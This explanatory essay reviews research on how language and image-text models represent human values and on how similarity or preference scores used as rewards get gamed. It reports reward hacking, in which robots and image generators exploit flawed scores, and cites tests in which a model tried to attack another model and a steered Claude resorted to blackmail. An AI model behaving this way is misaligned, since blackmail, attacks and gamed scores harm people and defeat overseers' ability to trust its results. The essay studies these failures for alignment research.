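Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied this using 227 pairs of short phrases, one better than the other. Some pairs differed morally, some in prudence, manners, taste or quality of reasoning, and some only in how good a thing or situation was. In 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters, they identified the attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words) that most influenced moral answers. When the phrase was followed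 by "is morally", these heads carried the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for the other judgements of conduct. Without the word "morally", the share for moral pairs was about 10% smaller. Adding a single direction to a model's internal state shifted both moral and non-moral judgements.

The moral direction in language models may therefore be a general direction of good and bad. This would not necessarily make the models unlike people, since psychologists disagree about whether human moral judgement relies on its own mental processes. It would matter to anyone using the direction to find out what is right, because a phrase about a rude remark and one about a theft could shift the same way along it. The models in this study did represent the difference, though, since they agreed with human annotators 81% to 92% of the time when asked what kind of matter a phrase was about.

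### Learning values with human-like similarities

A similarity structure can also help a model learn values it doesn't yet have, because it determines how the model generalises from feedback. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the example of a robot that is penalised for stealing candy. The robot should learn from this to avoid other harmful acts, without having to try each one.

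The agents in their analysis predict the value of new actions with

$$\hat y=K_*^\top K^{-1}y$$

where $y$ lists the feedback so far, $K$ the similarities among the actions already tried, and $K_*$ the similarities between those actions and the new ones. If the agent has tried only one action, and each action has a similarity of 1 to itself, the prediction is the feedback times the similarity. Suppose stealing candy brings a penalty of −10. An agent that gives stealing a coin a similarity of 0.9 to stealing candy predicts −9 for it. An agent that gives it a similarity of 0.1 predicts only −1, and may steal the coin to find out.

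In simulations, Wynn and colleagues gave 50 imaginary actions moral scores. At each step, an agent chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to that action's score. The most aligned agents used similarities between actions computed from the true scores. To make other agents less aligned, the researchers replaced up to 50 of the scores with random ones before computing the similarities. Over more than 2,300 runs with three learning methods, better-aligned agents took fewer immoral actions (correlations of −0.70 to −0.80) and needed fewer steps to learn (−0.61 to −0.74). Below a certain level of alignment, agents did worse than one that ignored similarity. The benefit partly results from the design, because a perfectly aligned agent's similarities were computed from the scores it had to learn.

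In the second experiment, people in the United States read short descriptions of 50 actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride, and rated how ethical the actions were and how similar they were to one another. Agents spent 1,000 steps learning about 25 of the actions, then made choices among the other 25 without feedback. The agents' measures of similarity between actions came from 20 language models, whose correlations with the human similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

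Agents with more human-like similarities chose more ethical actions, with a correlation of 0.36 during learning and 0.63 for the new actions. They also made fewer bad choices among the new actions (−0.69), but slightly more during learning (0.14). According to Wynn and colleagues, the extra bad choices were only just below the cut-off, and these agents made far fewer severely bad ones. The pattern was broadly similar for most of the other nine qualities the researchers tested, including fairness and honesty. It did not hold for difficulty, where more human-like similarities did not help with new actions.

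They also compared agents that used the human similarities directly with agents that treated actions as similar if their descriptions were about equally long:

| Source of similarities | Average ethical rating, learning | Bad choices per 1,000, learning | Average ethical rating, new actions | Bad choices per 1,000, new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Length of description | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |

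This is the most direct evidence that representational alignment can help with value alignment. Some of the benefit may arise because people's similarity judgements already reflect how wrong they think the actions are. But the same judgements also helped agents learn how enjoyable people found the actions, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

Reversing the sign of all the feedback in the formula reverses every prediction. An agent that represents similarities exactly as humans do would therefore learn to favour what people condemn as efficiently as what they approve of, if someone rewarded it for doing so.

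### Whether there is one set of values to converge on

In the discussion of Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one commenter argues that different minds will share a concept only if it depends mostly on the thing it describes. The concept of a tree plausibly meets this condition, since trees would exist even if nobody cared about them. Approval depends on who is approving, and justice probably also depends on people's social instincts and on accidents of evolution, so these concepts are less likely to meet it.

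Wentworth replies that values affect which abstractions a mind uses, but not which ones are available. He thinks the available ones are discrete, so that no natural concept is almost but not quite the same as "tree". If so, a few examples would be enough to identify the right concept. Another commenter doubts this and expects concepts to vary continuously with a system's goals, training and senses.

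Wentworth has since become more confident that the things people value are natural abstractions than that human values themselves are. Two people who disagree about how much liberty to give up for security may well have the same concepts of liberty and security. *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis?* also makes this distinction, and suggests that shared inputs could still make values easier to find.

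The objection is stronger against the idea that models learn a single set of values than against the idea that they learn to predict what people value. A good learner can discover what a particular group approves of, because that is a fact about the world. But there are many groups, and the structure of the world doesn't single out one group's values. In the PMI argument of Huh and colleagues, the probabilities of events occurring together are the same for everyone, but two people can see all the same events and approve of different ones.

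The BERT results show this problem. The students and the online participants differed by 0.8 on eating meat and by 0.7 on having a gun for self-defence. BERT's answer matched the students' on the gun and neither group's on meat, yet overall it correlated almost equally with both groups. Schramowski and colleagues warn that BERT may mainly reflect English-speaking cultures, because it was trained mostly on English books and Wikipedia. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that training mainly on English skews models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that the skew may persist in multilingual models.

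### Prejudice is human judgement too

Models also learn judgements that many people would reject on reflection. Schramowski and colleagues adapted their method from Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found a direction for gender in word representations. They also cite work by Aylin Caliskan and colleagues showing that learning algorithms can pick up traces of historical prejudice from language. BERT's moral direction shows signs of such prejudice in scoring "marry my girlfriend" and "marry my boyfriend" slightly differently.

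Image-text models such as CLIP could also learn human prejudices. If people use different words to caption photographs of men and women doing the same job, contrastive training will move the model's representations of those photographs apart, just as it separates two owls in the same pose when their captions name different species. Nothing in the training distinguishes useful differences in wording from prejudiced ones. The prejudice would even raise the model's score on a test of agreement with people if the participants shared it.

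Later training doesn't reliably remove such associations. Wynn and colleagues cite research suggesting that many current methods make openly objectionable answers less common but leave internal biases that resurface in further use. Developers who want to exclude prejudice therefore have to decide which human judgements to keep, and they can't do this just by measuring how closely a model agrees with people.

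### From representing values to preferring them

Moral directions influence how models answer moral questions. When Yu and colleagues added a multiple of a moral category's direction to a model's internal state, the model's answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to that multiple in 68 of 70 cases. Subtracting the direction shifted the answers the other way. The experiment doesn't show that a model will act on those answers.

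Training on human preferences probably matters more for behaviour than representational alignment does. Wynn and colleagues also had nine chat models choose actions for reward, and most averaged less than one immoral choice, which the researchers attribute to extensive training on human preferences. The correlation between a model's representational alignment and its average reward was only 0.10, but the task was too easy to reveal much about differences between the models.

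Harder tests show that human-like representations can lead to bad behaviour as well as good. The Cosmos Institute essay describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos tried to attack another model that had rejected its work, even though Mythos was the company's most aligned model when Anthropic described it in April 2026. The essay also describes an Anthropic study that found directions representing emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These came largely from the model's training text, and strengthening the one for desperation made the model more likely to resort to blackmail in a test.

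The essay argues that such failures look more like human corner-cutting than the pursuit of an alien goal, and concludes that models inherit "all of us", not only the best of us. That is plausible, but it weakens the case for alignment by default, because a model can then be very human-like and still do things that people condemn. The essay itself concedes that being able to play a good character does not make a model good if it can play a bad one equally well.

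Mantas Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that models' stated preferences become more coherent as models grow, and that people would find some of these preferences unacceptable. If so, larger models may increasingly have something like values of their own, but those values can be coherent without being similar to human values. Consistent answers to hypothetical choices are also limited evidence of what a model will do when it can act.

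## What happens when a human-like representation is used as a measure of value

A network that judges similarity roughly as people do can also score how well an output matches a goal. A developer can write the goal as a sentence, measure how close an image is to that sentence in CLIP's representation space, and train another system to increase this score, which is a proxy for what the developer wants. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising for it. How much goes wrong depends on how hard the system optimizes the score and on the kinds of errors it contains.

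### Choosing the best of many options

Let $V$ be an option's true value and $U$ its proxy score, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, an option with score $u$ is worth $0.8u$ on average. The highest-scoring of 10 options has an average score of about 1.54 and an average value of about 1.23. With 1,000 options, these averages rise to about 3.24 and 2.59. Choosing by true value would have given average values of 1.54 and 3.24, so the loss from using the proxy grows from 0.31 with 10 options to 0.65 with 1,000, even though the chosen option's average value still increases.

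Now suppose the proxy equals the true value for 999 of every 1,000 options. The remaining option has an error of at least 10, with no upper limit, that is unrelated to its value. The sizes of these errors can be distributed so that the overall correlation is again 0.8. The table compares the two proxies.

| Number of options | Value if chosen by true value | Value if chosen by proxy, normal errors | Value if chosen by proxy, rare huge errors |
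|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 1.52 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | about 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.08 | about 0.1 |

The second proxy makes a huge error on about one option in a thousand. A set of ten options includes such an error only 1% of the time, so the second proxy does better when there are few options. A set of ten thousand includes about ten such errors, and the proxy ranks the option with the largest one highest, almost regardless of its actual value. Anyone who checked both proxies on a hundred ordinary cases would most likely have preferred the second.

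*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. The proxy is $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. An error is heavy-tailed if very large errors are more common than any exponential decay would allow. If $X$ is independent of $V$ and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average $V$ of options with $U$ above a threshold approaches the average $V$ of all options as the threshold rises. If the tail of $X$ is instead light enough, as with normal errors, and $V$ has no upper limit, the average $V$ of the selected options rises without limit.

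Developers usually restrain training with a penalty on how far the system moves from its starting point $\pi_0$. The trained system $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two systems' behaviour differs and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy tails defeat this too. Suppose the original system's outputs score above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A new system could behave as before 99% of the time and produce an output scoring above 1,000 the other 1%. That adds about 10 to the average score for a divergence of less than 0.1. Producing an output that scores above a million, once in 100,000 times, adds the same 10 for a divergence of less than 0.0002. The average score can therefore rise as far as one likes while the system does almost nothing differently,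 and almost nothing better.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. The two language reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly gave light-tailed scores, which suggests light-tailed errors. But their reassuring result for light-tailed errors also assumes that errors are independent of value, and they doubt that this holds for real reward models. They also note that a bounded score rules out the catastrophic case. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so rewards based directly on it avoid that case, though they can still fail for another reason.

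### Ordinary images and optimised ones

A correlation describes the images on which someone measured it. Suppose that ordinary pictures vary in content, $c$, with a standard deviation of 3, and independently in colour saturation, $s$, with a standard deviation of 1. People's rating of a picture is $c-s$, because they dislike garish colours, but the proxy score is $c+s$. The correlation between the two is

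$$\frac{9-1}{9+1}=0.8$$

Choosing among ordinary pictures works as well as in the first example, but an image generator can also produce unusual ones. If it learns to raise saturation by 10 without changing the content, the score rises by 10 and the human rating falls by 10. The correlation of 0.8 was accurate, but it didn't reveal this problem because saturation hardly varies among ordinary pictures.

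The noise-like model metamers of Feather and colleagues show that real networks have such blind spots. People design adversarial inputs to exploit the same kind of weakness, but a system in training can exploit it without any intention, by trying many things and keeping whatever scores well.

### Similarity as a reward for agents

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of CLIP as a measure of value in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated humanoid robot by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and repeats those that bring reward. The reward was the cosine similarity between CLIP's representation of the current picture and its representation of a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

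A human rater judged that the robot succeeded 100% of the time on five of the eight tasks, including kneeling and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips 64% of the time and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may have made standing on one leg impossible.

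The successes depended on the pictures resembling what CLIP had seen. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot succeeded at kneeling 36% of the time. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%. Agreement between CLIP's reward and human labels improved smoothly across four sizes of CLIP, but the robot learned to kneel only with the largest and scored 0% with the other three. A modest gain in agreement can evidently decide whether training succeeds, and the agreement score alone would not have been enough to predict which size would work. Rocamonde and colleagues left it to later work to study how such rewards hold up under stronger optimisation.

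Later work has mostly been less favourable to raw similarity. According to *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), cosine similarity can reward half-finished tasks, steps in the wrong order, and actions that lead somewhere else but whose descriptions share words with the instruction. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that similarity rewards were unreliable and made training unstable, while a reward learned from an image-text model's ratings worked better. *MARVL* (2026) reports that text and image representations match poorly on robot tasks. Researchers still use similarity, though. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) includes LPIPS, the measure fitted to human judgements of distorted patches, as one of its rewards for robot training.

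Many newer systems ask an image-text model directly whether the robot has succeeded, but the robot can still earn reward without completing the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to assemble a nut, using a version of the open model Qwen3-VL to judge success. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model tended to classify the task as complete too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut, and the arm learned to produce these false successes.

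### When success and failure rise together

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that is harder to notice. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer and trained it on the scores of Robometer, a model that estimates from camera frames whether a robot has followed its instruction. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points and left the wrong-drawer rate about the same.

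Robometer had looked trustworthy beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure from the untrained robot's attempts, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The average was high because the robot achieved very little in most of the failed attempts, which made them easy to recognise.

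The same fact explains what training did. Under a KL penalty, the ideal trained system makes each attempt $\tau$ more or less likely according to its reward:

$$\pi(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

With a strong penalty, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts. Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 over all attempts. Successes and wrong-drawer failures therefore both became more common, while low-scoring failures became less common.

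This rule uses only the robot's behaviour before training, so it can give advance warning. Luo and colleagues applied a version of it to nine studies, seven of them before training, and its predictions were correct for all nine. In a block-stacking task, it identified the only one of three arrangements in which the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube. The error rate in that arrangement rose from 20% to 69%. The drawer result also held on a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training and 24.2% after.

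### Image generators and preference scores

Image generation is a more direct case, because several of the scores used there are CLIP with further training on human choices between pictures. The first version of the Human Preference Score (HPS) was made this way, as was PickScore. Such scores can be very good on ordinary outputs. *HPSv3* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between a later version of HPS and people's ordering of image generators. Plain CLIP similarity did worst of the measures the paper compared.

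Problems arise when developers train a generator to raise the score. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reported over-detailed pictures with fine-grained noise, and *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that as the score used for training rises, other scores usually fall or rise only slowly.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained one generator on several different rewards. Training on HPS raised the HPS score and a separate aesthetic score, but lowered scores for whether the picture contained what the prompt described. The pictures became vivid and oversaturated. Training on an object detector's score produced simple scenes that contained the right objects but looked worse. Under every reward, the generator produced distorted objects and duplicated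 limbs.

To see why the rewards had not prevented this, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures in which people had marked one picture as having such artifacts and the other as clean. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score 53% of the time. The aesthetic score did so only 42% of the time, so it slightly favoured the flawed pictures. The best existing score, ImageReward, reached 68%. Even so, the generator trained on HPS beat the original on all three qualities that a separate benchmark measured, including realism.

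In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on far more human judgements, about 5 million votes from a public website where people compare pictures. They then used this reward model alone to train the generator FLUX.2-dev. The reward kept rising, but picture quality soon levelled off and then declined. Even the best of the five saved versions won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original, roughly a tie. For a second generator, Ideogram 4, the best version won just 26.6%.

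A Gemini model judged those comparisons. Neither this study nor that of Hong and colleagues had people rate one generator repeatedly as its score rose, so the evidence for a decline comes mainly from model judges, rival scores and the researchers' own inspection. This evidence is consistent across studies, but a direct human measurement would be better. Human ratings do show that the choice of reward has large effects after training. In *HPSv3++* (2026), 12 people compared pictures from two copies of a generator, one trained on HPSv3 and the other on an updated score, and preferred the second copy 77.5% of the time.

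### Representing values and acting on them

The problems described so far come from flaws in the score. If a system instead represents what people value but doesn't act on it, improving the representation won't help.

The most relevant evidence is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They found that further training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks. Because this finding is about conduct, it leaves open whether the training damaged the model's representation of good behaviour or only changed how the model uses it.

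In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then took a direction for honesty from the original model and added it to the internal state of the retrained one. Depending on the method, the honesty score rose to 74.6% or 79.4%, above its original level, and the rate of misaligned answers fell to between 20% and 25%.

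The direction for honesty had evidently survived the training in a usable form, even though the model behaved less honestly. This is good evidence that a model's behavior can change while at least one value-related part of its representation stays in place, but it covers only honesty in one model. About half of the misaligned answers remained, so either they had little to do with honesty or the correction was too crude. Researchers may also be able to steer a model with a direction that did not influence its behavior beforehand.

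Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal response to a question before the narrow training partly predicts how badly it will answer afterwards. The narrow training also shifted the model's internal state in similar ways for the training questions and unrelated ones. These results may mean that a human-like similarity structure helps bad behaviour spread, just as it helped Wynn and colleagues' agents generalise from accurate moral feedback.

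### What might help

The simplest precaution is to optimise less, which limits the damage from a bad reward but doesn't correct the reward. The selection example supports this, because the proxy with rare huge errors was nearly perfect for choosing among 10 options. Results from actual training are mixed. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures grew steadily as training moved their robots further from the starting point, so a gentler setting only delayed the failures. Ban and colleagues compared five trained versions of Ideogram 4 with the original, and none matched it, even though the earliest had gone through just 30 rounds of training.

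The system could also hold back where the score is uncertain. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to check whether several scorers disagree, which helps only if they make different mistakes. In the first selection example, the error had a variance of 0.56 and the true value had a variance of 1. Averaging ten such scorers with independent errors would raise the correlation with true value from 0.8 to 0.97. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the correlation with true value rises only to 0.87, and adding more scorers barely helps.

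Scorers descended from the same models and trained on similar votes probably share errors. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of filling in missing parts of pictures, suggests that preference scores may share biases. Its combined score was still more robust than most single ones, ranking first or second in 11 of 12 comparisons for one generator and 7 of 12 for another. Hong and colleagues found that combining HPS with an object detector made training steadier but didn't stop the artifacts, which neither score penalised. Both studies tested averaging, so they provide little evidence about whether a system that avoided uncertain cases would do better.

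Fresh human feedback has worked best so far, and small amounts can help a lot if they target the errors that optimisation exploits. With about 200 labelled pictures, Hong and colleagues built an extra reward that scored the clean picture higher 80% of the time. Adding it to HPS made the generator's pictures more realistic but somewhat lowered their aesthetic score. Gumbsch and colleagues used three human demonstrations of a robot placing a can to rewrite the judge's instructions. On those demonstrations, the judge's false alarms fell from 26.1% to zero, but it began to miss 31.2% of real successes. Ban and colleagues combined their preference score with checklists of what each prompt required. In blind public votes, the resulting version of FLUX.2-dev was rated 69 points higher than the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons.

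Such repairs cover only the failures somebody has noticed. Ban and colleagues wrote detectors for garbled text and unwanted photorealism after examining 205 bad pictures, and pictures with a third kind of flaw would have passed them. People therefore have to keep looking at the system's output. The check that Luo and colleagues propose reduces this work, because someone has to label only 120 to 512 attempts before training, compared with the 5,040 attempts in a single training run.

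Human-like representations can still be useful for learning values if a system learns a reward from them instead of treating them as the reward. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains a small network to predict rewards from the representations of existing vision and language models, because looking similar to the goal doesn't always mean making progress towards it.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *RoboReward*. They kept the vision part of Qwen3-VL frozen and trained the rest on about 45,000 examples of robot videos with progress scores, some from people and many from an automatic procedure. They then trained a real robot arm with three sources of reward and counted successes in 20 trials per task.

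| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey (%) | Opening a drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, used as it was | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward | 50 | 80 |
| A person judging each attempt | 75 | 90 |

In simulation, reward models that agreed better with the true scores also produced better robots, with a correlation of 0.83. This suggests that accuracy on ordinary cases is useful despite Goodhart's law. But Luo and colleagues used the same RoboReward model as a second test in their drawer experiment, and the robot again learned to open the wrong drawer more often. On both real-robot tasks, asking a person to judge every attempt still worked best.
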